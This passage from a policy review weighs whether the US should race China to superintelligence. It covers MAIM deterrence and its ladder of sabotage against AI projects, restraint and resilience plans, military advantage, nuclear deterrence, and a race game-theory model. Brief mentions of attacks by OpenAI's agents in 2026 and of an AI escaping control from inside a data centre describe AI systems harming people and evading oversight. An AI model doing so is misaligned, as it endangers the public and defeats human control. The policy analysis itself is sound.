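Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish between racing out of national self-interest and racing because it is morally right. The moral case also assumes that the racing country's victory would be much better for the world than its rival's. They argue mainly against the case from self-interest, because it assumes less, and say that their arguments also refute the moral case. That is plausible when the danger is extinction, which is even worse on moral views that count future generations than it is from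 the standpoint of national self-interest. It is less clear for someone who expects a reckless dictatorship to win if everyone else drops out of the race.

The critics' best reply is that the 20% isn't fixed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing gives a rival a reason to race and evidence that restraint won't work, so a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to build the system. If restraint brought the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%, even the government that cared only about its survival should hold back. They don't say what a country should do if its rival were certain to race regardless, because they think that certainty is unrealistic. This leaves the hardest case unanswered, though a country that raced for this reason would need good evidence that its rival was certain to race.

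The example also leaves out the other barriers. The American project would lose its advantage if it also had just over an 11% chance of causing an equally ruinous war. Barnett and Scher would reject the 10% figure, since they expect superintelligence built in a race to be misaligned whoever builds it, in which case better managers would make little difference.

A country can also improve how its rival manages AI without winning the race. No state gains if another loses control of its AI, so Rendall and colleagues want the United States to share what it learns about alignment. During the Cold War, it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Alignment research may be harder to share, because a method that makes an AI follow instructions more reliably can also make it more useful to a military rival.

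### Whether both sides could hold back

Showing that a race is terrible doesn't give a government an alternative if restraint is impossible. Katzke and Futerman believe the United States and China face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if it expected the other to do the same. The worse a race looks to both governments, the less certain each needs to be that the other is complying. For the same reason, AI Frontiers proposes that the two countries begin with talks between officials and technical experts, to reach a shared understanding of the danger before they agree on inspections.

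*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that a pause would serve both countries' interests only if both think losing control would be bad enough compared with the benefits of winning. Roussel and colleagues judge that the scope for such a pause is limited at present, though growing. In one of their outcomes, the leading country pauses but the country behind keeps going because it sees a chance to overtake. Persuading only Washington that racing defeats its own purpose would therefore not be enough.

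The case for restraint also depends on large AI projects being hard to hide. Katzke and Futerman rely on this visibility to argue both that a race would provoke an attack and that each side could check on the other. They acknowledge that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, could make a superintelligence project harder to control. Such a project would also be harder for a rival to find and bomb. These changes could therefore make a secret race less likely to start a war, but also make an agreement harder to verify.

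They expect an agreement to need little enforcement, because neither side would want to break one that kept both of them safe. If one side did want to, they think the prospect of war might be enough to stop it, so their alternative to racing still includes the threat of attack as a backup.

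## The case for deterrence without a winner

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang don't expect anyone to win a race to superintelligence, because the countries about to lose would sabotage the leader first. Their strategy starts from this threat of attack, and they hope that agreements will grow out of it. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI.

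*Superintelligence Strategy* calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stalemate in which neither superpower dared launch a nuclear attack because the other could still destroy it in return.

### A ladder of sabotage

A rival's superintelligence endangers a state whether or not the rival can control it. If the rival keeps control, it may be able to dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, even its allies are in danger. Promises would not help much. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, doubt that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would reassure Russia.

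A threatened state would begin with espionage. It could then secretly degrade the rival's training runs, launch cyberattacks on its data centres, and sabotage their equipment or power supply. Missile strikes on data centres are among the most severe steps, followed by attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* adds the assassination of leading researchers and, as the most extreme step, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics across the United States. Starting with the milder steps gives the racing state several chances to back down.

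For the threat to deter, each side has to meet four conditions:

- It can see enough of the other's work to know when it is becoming dangerous, at first through spies and later, ideally, through inspections.
- It can do serious damage. Hendrycks and Khoja think this is fairly easy at present, because data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily, laboratory security is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile.
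- It can convince the other side that it would really attack, and make clear roughly what would provoke it.
- It leaves its own projects open to the same treatment.

The last condition is the reverse of Aschenbrenner's plan, which begins by securing the laboratories. Delaney suggests that people who want MAIM to work should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity, so that China can see into American projects and disrupt them without resorting to missiles. They should also want data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people.

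Threats of this kind don't work on terrorists, so *Superintelligence Strategy* adds nonproliferation. The United States and China would each track advanced chips much as governments track nuclear material, prevent smuggling, and keep dangerous models away from terrorists and rogue states. The third part is competitiveness. States would keep using AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces, giving up only the sudden bid for dominance.

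Supporters of racing want a winner to end the danger, whereas under MAIM states would continue to manage it. Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM can hold off the most destabilising projects "for some years", until states can move to deterrence that they can verify more reliably. Even then, governments would have to keep watching one another for as long as any of them could build superintelligence.

### Drawing a line that outsiders can see

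Hendrycks and his colleagues propose drawing the red line at an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems does AI research without human help. They choose it because it is the most likely way for one country to get far ahead, and also a likely way to lose control.

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis objects that this leaves the response about as late as possible. If the automated researchers needed only days or weeks to produce superintelligence, a rival might not notice in time to act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts put the process at months to years, but they would accept an earlier red line if those forecasts proved too optimistic.

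The objection that a country could cross the line a little at a time is harder to answer. Developers can hand over their research to AI task by task, and no single task seems worth a war. AI already does most of the programming at Anthropic, and an outsider couldn't easily tell how much more it would have to do before the research counted as fully autonomous. Abecassis adds that training a model to be better at ordinary programming will probably make it better at AI research too. Even its developers can't predict how much better, and they may improve it further after training.

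Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a vague red line can still deter. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. The example only partly supports their argument, because everyone notices when a power grid goes down, but a company could automate the last part of its research without anyone outside knowing.

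Projects may also become harder to find. Wildeford and Delaney warn in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that developers might build underground or spread their training across many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these measures would slow a racing country down and cost it money. That is true for now, but better methods of distributed training would make it cheaper to use many sites.

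Inspections would solve much of this, and *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes using the threat of sabotage to demand them. Abecassis argues that this is circular, because the threat has to refer to a red line that a government can monitor, and the government can't monitor it without inspections. The government could instead threaten targets unrelated to dangerous AI, but other states have good reason to resist blackmail.

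He would rather draw the line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at large concentrations of computing power. Governments can see these fairly easily. A line that early would stop anyone from developing advanced AI, so his version of MAIM looks a lot like the halt that MIRI favours, enforced by sabotage.

### Whether sabotage would do more than delay

If a government sees the line crossed and attacks, Abecassis doubts that this would stop the project. Developers who found that someone had tampered with a training run could go back to an earlier copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably damaged only about 11% of those it could have hit. In the AI war games Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotage each other's projects, which slows both down but never stops either. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting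 Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

Abecassis thinks the prospect of a mere delay won't deter a government that believes it is competing for control of the world. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against such a government, because the government would have to spend heavily on protecting its project. Threats aimed specifically at fully automated research might also push it towards less risky methods. If it ignored every warning, other countries would at least know its intentions.

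This is a large concession, since making superintelligence harder to build falls far short of preventing it. But Abecassis may underrate delay. If automated researchers work as fast as Aschenbrenner expects, an attack that sets a country back three months could erase a narrow lead, though a country two years ahead could withstand it. Rivals fear a long lead most, so the threat of attack may be weakest when they most need it.

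### The risk of war

Sabotage could also start the kind of war that deterrence is meant to prevent. Wildeford and Delaney note that the Trump administration's 2018 review of nuclear policy allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. If American officials expected that, they would have little reason to take China's threats seriously.

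Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make a race to superintelligence dangerous with or without MAIM. They think discussing the red lines and the steps of the ladder in advance would make miscalculation less likely. They are right that the danger exists without MAIM, as Katzke and Futerman's case against racing shows, but a doctrine of sabotage could still add to it. Mazarr fears that each side would scrutinise the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", ready to start a war over ambiguous signs.

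He also thinks that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. That deterrence worked because neither superpower could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM relies on countries being ready to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two differ and compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison isn't very reassuring, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

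An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, objects more broadly that if the first country to build AGI gains an almost unlimited advantage, each side will prefer launching an unfinished, unsafe system to letting the other go first. Everyone shares the risk of extinction, but only the winner gets the advantage. Both sides therefore keep racing, knowing that the technology is dangerous but fearing defeat more. The Lowy Institute calls this situation the "suicide region".

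This is a good objection to relying on punishment after the fact, since a country that dominates the world has no punishment to fear. It is less effective against MAIM, because the sabotage would come before anyone had won. A bigger prize makes the leading country more willing to ignore threats and its rival more willing to carry them out, so the outcome depends largely on whether the sabotage works. The argument also assumes that governments would find defeat worse than a high risk of extinction.

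There is some evidence that people who believe in a large prize will take more risks to win it. *Infinite Potential*, from the American research organisation RAND, describes an exercise RAND ran about a race to AGI. Participants' views about the advantage of being first influenced how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous.

Delaney estimates that MAIM has about a 25% chance of working. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese sabotage will delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. These numbers are guesses, but they illustrate how someone can think each step more likely than not and still expect the whole sequence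 to fail. Even if each step had an 80% chance, the whole sequence would have only about a 50% chance.

According to Delaney, whether MAIM would be desirable depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much a slowdown would improve the odds of solving alignment, and how a future shared with China compares with one the United States dominates. Someone who expects a rushed superintelligence to kill everyone might accept a considerable risk of war to prevent its development.

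### Mazarr's plan for restraint and resilience

Mazarr, who works at RAND, proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He doubts that superintelligence will arrive in a sudden leap, and expects many small steps instead, with much faster progress in some fields than in others. Scientists would still have to test an AI's discoveries, and factories would still have to make its products, so no single advance would let one country dominate the other.

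On this view the danger comes mostly from a growing number of separate incidents. Terrorists might design a pathogen, hackers might use AI to attack a power grid, or an AI system might cause serious harm without anyone directing it to. Destroying Chinese data centres would do little to protect the United States from any of these.

Mazarr's alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, has four parts:

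1. **Restraint and reassurance.** Besides promising not to attack, the two countries cooperate on dangers that both fear, such as biological weapons designed with AI.
2. **Intelligence.** The United States watches China's progress closely, and looks for signs of misuse and loss of control anywhere.
3. **Investment.** It keeps developing and applying AI so that it doesn't fall decisively behind and feel driven to desperate measures.
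4. **Resilience.** It disperses and protects its data centres, improves cybersecurity, and prepares the public and essential services to cope with disruption.

Mazarr considers resilience the most important part, and it is where he disagrees most with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who want both countries' AI projects to remain vulnerable. Protecting the projects makes a surprise attack pointless if progress is gradual, as Mazarr expects, but if one country does pull away quickly, its rival will have given up the easiest ways to stop it. He admits that governments might act rashly if they saw a single decisive threshold approaching, but thinks that closer monitoring and greater resilience would lessen the shock.

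Events in 2026 support both sides of this dispute. The attacks by OpenAI's agents that summer look like the separate incidents Mazarr expected, but the acceleration Amodei reported could produce the sudden lead Mazarr thinks unlikely.

His plan has no final victory and no date at which the danger ends. The United States would have to stay resilient and keep up with China indefinitely.

### Riding out the transition

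In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller, also of RAND, describes three kinds of strategy for averting an attack on AI projects. A country can make an attack unlikely to succeed, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rivals so that they see less reason to attack. Threatening retaliation works poorly against covert sabotage, because the victim may not know whom to punish. Mueller also stresses that what leaders believe about AI matters more than what it can do. A government might attack because it fears a rival's AI could disable its nuclear weapons, even if no AI could do that.

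Mueller later helped develop a strategy that relies mainly on making attacks less likely to succeed. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop counters to the new military capabilities that AI gives its adversaries. The name presumably comes from nuclear planning, where a force "rides out" an attack if it survives and can still respond.

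Rideout is a plan to avoid disaster however AI develops and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible afterwards, without trying to win the race or slow it down. The United States could do much of this alone, whereas Mazarr's promises of restraint require a response from Beijing. But stronger data centres would not protect against a system that escapes human control from inside one, and because Rideout doesn't limit the pace of AI, other policies would have to deal with that risk.

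Like Mazarr's plan, Rideout would manage the danger without ending it. This approach makes most sense to people who doubt that the race has a finish. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argues that weapons have always spread quickly to other countries able to build them, and that AI will spread even faster. It predicts a US-China competition with "no clear end state, no finish line". *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that in a world where AI accidents are normal, even a modest advantage in resilience could grow into a decisive competitive advantage. If so, the United States would have reason to invest in resilience even if it cared only about competing with China.

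### Sharing the off switch

MAIM in its usual form leaves the decision to attack with a few great powers, while multi-sovereign deterrence would spread the power to stop dangerous AI among many states. Under one version, an international body would gather most of the world's advanced computing power in a few guarded sites and develop AI there under supervision. Its model is the European Coal and Steel Community of the 1950s, which put two industries essential to war under shared control.

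The member states would hold remote off switches for the chips, and a minority of perhaps 30% could use them together, so the majority couldn't protect a dangerous project and no single country could shut down everyone's AI. Countries with suitable missiles could still destroy a site as a last resort, for example if the wrong people took control of the international body.

France, Britain and other willing countries could start without the United States or China. They would strengthen their nuclear deterrents and warn that they might act against anyone who built very advanced AI outside a cooperative system. Washington probably wouldn't accept such a warning from its allies, and it might respond by hiding and protecting its projects, which would make shared control harder. The accompanying offer of membership is more attractive, because members would share the technology developed within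 the system.

Of these alternatives, shared control comes closest to ending the danger without a winner, since a country with few chips of its own could hardly race. But it would work only with permanent supervision. As algorithms improved, developers could build dangerous systems with fewer chips, so the body would have to control smaller and smaller amounts of computing power. The body would also begin to look like Bostrom's singleton, and the off switches would have to protect its members from it as well as from one another.

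## Would the first to superintelligence gain a decisive and lasting advantage?

Mazarr doubts that any single advance in AI would let one country dominate another, but most supporters of racing assume that the first to reach superintelligence could do so. Aschenbrenner is one of the few who explain how. In the scenario he describes in *Situational Awareness*, AI takes over AI research, and the leading country pulls away from its rivals. Billions of automated scientists then invent new weapons, robot factories mass-produce them, and the weapons destroy a rival's nuclear forces before it can use them.

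He also thinks a lead of a few months might be enough if the first superintelligences could shut down a rival's armed forces by hacking, or guide small swarms of drones to kill its leaders. Someone who doubts his argument about robot factories could therefore still expect a decisive advantage.

### Whether the leader would pull away

AI already speeds up its own development. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. According to METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argued in July 2026 that this increase means coding agents alone have plausibly more than doubled what individual Anthropic researchers can do. That is well short of the tenfold pace Aschenbrenner expects, and a company speeds up less than its researchers do if they have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

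In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, tested on a sample of the company's own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

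If AI caused the change by improving AI research, Aschenbrenner's first step is well under way. But the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and when it fixed the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated human research all at once. The steep fall would then reflect the company catching up to where it should have been, and it would soon level off. gw doesn't claim to know this is right, only that other explanations have to be more convincing.

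Loss is also an incomplete measure of what a model can do. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). The Swedish news site Techkoll also reports that OpenAI's loss broke its earlier trend while two broader indices of capability did not (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet*, 2026). The change in loss therefore doesn't show that AI is now becoming more capable seven times as fast as before.

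A developer whose progress speeds up may not gain a lasting lead. In the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist compares the two leading American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, on an index of capability. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering, and it dominated the frontier for a while. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, and it overtook OpenAI. OpenAI's apparent runaway lead lasted about as long as it took a competitor to adopt a similar method. A Chinese developer with fewer chips might take longer to do the same, though.

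Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise a more general doubt in *Against racing to AGI*. Suppose AI improves through a long series of levels. Level 30 might give a country a decisive advantage over a rival at level 15 but very little over one at level 29. If so, the leader needs a wide lead, and reaching a particular level first isn't enough. They also cite an argument by Brundage and Werner that adding computing power and data brings diminishing returns, which makes advancing the frontier harder than catching up with it. Better algorithms might avoid those diminishing returns, but nobody knows whether each improvement would keep making the next one easier.

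A small lead could still suddenly matter in some contests. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), writing for OpenAI in *AI and International Security*, give the example of military planning. A move may look good for several steps before it turns out to be a trap. A side that can plan just far enough ahead to see such traps can set them for an opponent that can't, and the opponent has no way to avoid them. They add that AI's abilities in mathematics, coding and other tasks have tended to improve together, so the developer that reaches one important threshold first may also be first to reach many others.

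### The gap between the United States and China

Recent estimates of China's distance from the frontier don't agree, partly because they measure different things:

- Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap in performance at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).
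- In October, the state-owned newspaper China Daily gave a figure of about 3%, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).
- A report from Mozilla put Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, four months behind the American frontier, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.
- In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that the gap could grow to as much as nine months.

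The percentages are hard to interpret because a large difference in ability can produce a small difference in score when the best models get nearly everything right on a test. None of these comparisons includes models that American companies keep for their own use, such as the internal one in OpenAI's loss data.

How much a lead of a few months matters depends on the speed of progress. Suppose China is six months behind when an American company starts to make ten years' progress in a year. By the time China reaches the same point and speeds up too, the American company is five years ahead, measured at the old pace. The gap stays at five years for as long as both move at the new pace. Once the leader runs into limits and slows down, China closes most of the gap within six months. Supporters of racing are therefore right that a steady gap in months can become a large gap in capability, but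 in this example the large gap is temporary unless the leader uses it to stop its rival.

### Theft and copying

A gap of months could also shrink if China stole a leading company's models instead of developing its own. On a widely used five-level security scale, a company at level 5 could protect its models even from a well-resourced state that made stealing them a top priority. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that, as of 2025, observers generally placed AI companies at level 2 or 3, and that a company couldn't reach level 4 or 5 with a few months of quick fixes.

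This shows that China could probably steal a leading model, but it isn't evidence that China has done so. The narrow gap isn't good evidence of theft either, since capable Chinese researchers could have kept up through their own work. Rivals can also use an easier method called distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one, without having to break in. Ahmed lists a crackdown on distillation, along with export controls, among the pressures on Chinese laboratories. If the crackdown widens the gap, that will suggest that copying had kept it narrow.

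During an intelligence explosion, a stolen model would go out of date faster. If progress were ten times as fast as before, a model stolen six months ago would be behind by five years' worth of progress at the old pace. But a follower with enough chips could use a stolen model to start the second intelligence explosion that Aschenbrenner fears, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that AI could provide some of the expertise the follower lacked.

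Secrets can also leak without spies. Pruet and colleagues point out that a good enough AI could work out technical secrets independently, as academic cryptographers once reinvented a method of encryption that British intelligence had kept secret for years. Companies also publish some useful information deliberately. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's chief scientist accepted that publishing the company's loss data would give competitors a clearer picture of its position, but thought shared safety standards were more urgent.

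### The Gulf War and the step from ideas to weapons

Aschenbrenner's main evidence that a technological lead can win a war is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. Attackers normally want three to five times as many soldiers as an entrenched defender, but the American-led coalition barely matched Iraq in troops, tanks and artillery. It still won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

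He attributes this to the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years in technology such as guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. None of it was beyond the Iraqis' understanding. Since he expects superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade, he thinks a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's.

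His arithmetic is reasonable. At ten times the normal pace, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 or 30 years of ordinary progress. But by the same calculation, China's present lag of four to nine months would equal about three to seven and a half years, a much smaller advantage than the coalition had over Iraq.

The comparison also ignores that the coalition's lead was in weapons already built and soldiers already trained, while a superintelligence would begin with designs. When Pruet and colleagues wrote in February 2026, it was uncertain whether a superintelligence could even produce those designs as fast as Aschenbrenner expects. They contrast Microsoft's goal of fitting 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25 with the worry of the researchers Kapoor and Narayanan that AI might slow science down if its accurate predictions let people hold on to wrong theories for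 longer. Lorica notes that lower loss has since come with advances in mathematics and cybersecurity. In those fields, an AI can check much of its work on a computer, but a new missile has to be tested in flight.

Progress may also depend on what companies train their models to do. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures of capability around the time reasoning models appeared. It did not speed up on the fourth, which gave models only five attempts at each task and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training hadn't focused on working under those conditions. Faster progress on coding tests is therefore only weak evidence of faster progress in weapons research.

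After scientists invent something, an army still has to learn to use it. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, compared an army that can't do this to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. He told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it.

Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe reach a similar conclusion from the history of general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which change many industries at once. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, Ding and Dafoe think it rather unlikely that any country will quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. On this view, the country that gains most from a technology is the one that spreads it through its economy and armed forces, which may not be the one that invented it. Factory owners at first used electricity only to replace their old central source of mechanical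 power, and they took time to find better ways to use it. So a country a few months behind in AI could gain more than the leader by adopting it faster.

History is an imperfect guide here because electricity couldn't redesign a factory or write a training manual, and a superintelligence could do both. It might shorten the years of trial and error that earlier technologies needed, but it would have more trouble speeding up people's decisions. The political scientist James Fearon argues in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm has to pass through thousands of small decisions about factories, budgets and training, made by people who want different things and don't share what they know. A government that feared for its survival could overrule many of them, as governments do in wartime, but that still takes time.

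### Production at scale

Aschenbrenner also expects robots to do physical work, which he thinks could let an economy grow by tens of percent a year and produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. In his view, the leader's economy would be far larger than its rivals' within a decade at most.

Much of this depends on how long the lead lasts. In an example with invented growth rates, two countries have economies of equal size, each growing by 3% a year. One gets superintelligence and starts to grow by 30% a year, and the other does the same when it gets superintelligence too. The table compares the resulting economic lead with the technological lead if technology advances at ten times the ordinary pace.

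| Lead in superintelligence | Technological lead, in years of ordinary progress | How much larger the leader's economy becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.3 | 8% |
| 9 months | 7.5 | 19% |
| 2 years | 20 | 59% |
| 3 years | 30 | 101% |

A lead of a few months gives the leader hardly any advantage in size. The leader could still gain a large advantage in weapons by converting existing factories to make them, so the last column probably understates the danger to the rival. But the rival could also convert its factories, though it would be making older designs.

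Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see production as a serious obstacle because robotics has progressed slowly and military strength depends largely on how many of the most important weapons a country has. If they are right, production may not even favour the United States. Aschenbrenner himself writes that China is better than America at building things. Even if America led in software, China might then have time to copy America's new weapons and produce more of them.

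Hacking is the best candidate for a quick advantage because it needs no weapons factories. Pruet and colleagues think AI might first become extraordinary in a few narrow fields, such as cybersecurity. Fearon accepts that a country able to fix all its own weaknesses while disabling an enemy's communications could gain a great advantage in conventional war, at least briefly. He is much less worried about the threat to nuclear weapons.

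### Whether nuclear deterrents would survive

The Gulf War may be a poor guide to a conflict with China or Russia, mainly because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Fearon argues that nuclear weapons changed war because they let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. A lead that would once have won a war may now be enough to defeat the enemy's army but not to protect one's own cities. North Korea has about 7% of America's population and 2% of China's, and a tiny economy by comparison, but its arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion by either.

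The owner of a superintelligence could escape this only by destroying nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons before launch or stopping nearly all of them in flight. Aschenbrenner thinks the owner could do both. Better sensors would find the quietest submarines and the trucks that carry mobile missiles. Millions of mouse-sized drones could slip across the border and sabotage the weapons, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

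Fearon, who means his argument to cover superintelligence as well as AGI, replies that such an attack has too many parts. The attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at nearly the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could test in the real world. The defender can add decoys, and the RAND researcher Edward Geist argues that combining data from so many sensors may be beyond any computer. In 1991, the coalition struggled to find Iraq's mobile Scud launchers even though it controlled the sky.

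The standard for success is also extremely high. If an attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and the attempts were independent, it would have only about a 37% chance of destroying them all. Even at 99.9% each, the chance that at least one survived would be nearly one in ten. These numbers are invented, but few governments would accept such odds for a victory they might win some other way.

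Missile defence has the same problem. Aschenbrenner cites an Iranian attack on Israel in which the defenders intercepted "99%" of 300 missiles. That was a great success against ordinary warheads, but if the three that got through had been nuclear, Israel could have lost three cities. A country could also find ways around better defences. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence. Fearon adds that a government could smuggle small bombs into an enemy's country in advance, much as traffickers smuggle drugs.

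A cyberattack looks more promising because exploiting one weakness might disable every weapon at once. Fearon thinks the effect would be temporary, since the target could repair its systems unless the attacker followed up with bombs or overthrew the government. He also thinks countries could protect themselves by isolating these systems more thoroughly from outside networks and relying on printed tables of random codes.

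Most of these defences take time to prepare, and Pruet and colleagues show how little time there might be. They imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have made a century's progress, while the last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would still be awaiting its first deployment. Detection science would already be fifty years ahead of what the Navy could have expected at the end of that submarine's life. One possible route to such progress is better superconductors, which could make very sensitive detectors of a hull's magnetism practical, but no one had confirmed a breakthrough when Pruet and colleagues wrote.

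Fearon passes on a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could move missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters couldn't reach them. This odd-sounding idea illustrates how many options a threatened country has, though it would need to use them before the attacker was ready. A deterrent seems likely to survive a lead of several months, because the leader would have to invent, build and deploy an entire new arsenal in that time. A rival that fell ten years behind and did little about it would be in much more danger.

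Nobody can rule out a weapon that no human has thought of. Fearon admits that he would have no answer if AI could control people's minds, including those of generals and leaders. But he objects when people respond to every defence by imagining a new power. If superintelligence can do anything that physics allows, he says, racing for it makes little sense, because no safeguards could make even one's own government trustworthy enough to hold such powers. That is a fair reply to advocates of racing, though it doesn't show that the powers are impossible.

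### Dominance without disarmament

The leader might try to dominate a nuclear rival by threatening it, without disarming it first. Fearon compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The side with the stronger army doesn't necessarily win, because the other side may care more about the outcome and bid higher. A leader could probably use superintelligence to win disputes over things its rival considers minor. It would be less likely to succeed in demanding that the rival give up its own AI programme or its government, because the rival would accept much more risk to keep them.

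A rival's ability to retaliate also affects how long the advantage would last. Bostrom's original idea was that a leader could use its lead to keep others from catching up. If the rival can still retaliate, the leader can't safely bomb the rival's data centres and has only export controls, bargaining and covert sabotage. Unless these work and the leader keeps control of its own AI throughout, the advantage ends when the rival reaches superintelligence some months or years later. By then the rival will have had strong reason to improve its nuclear forces.

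## What game-theoretic models say about when racing is rational

A country deciding whether to race to superintelligence has to consider what its rival will do as well as how much coming first is worth. Game theorists study such decisions with simplified models in which each player makes the choice that serves it best, given what it expects the others to do. An outcome is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if no player could do better by changing only its own choice. A model can show which assumptions about the value and danger of superintelligence would make racing rational, but not whether those assumptions are true.

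### How competition wears away safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

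Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If there are n teams, each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But there was a 1/n chance that it would have won anyway, and it has now made that victory more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when

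s = µ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. So teams take fewer precautions when there are more of them and when they dislike each other more. They take more when µ is large, because cutting safety then does little to make up for a lack of skill.

The table gives the chance of disaster when µ is 1. At that value, the least capable team can catch up with a fully cautious leader by dropping all its precautions.

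| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

A surprising result is that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. If the leader knows every team's capability, it takes only as much care as its lead over the second team allows, which is almost none in a close race. If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take risks with safety, and sometimes every team is weak, so the winner is one that took those risks.

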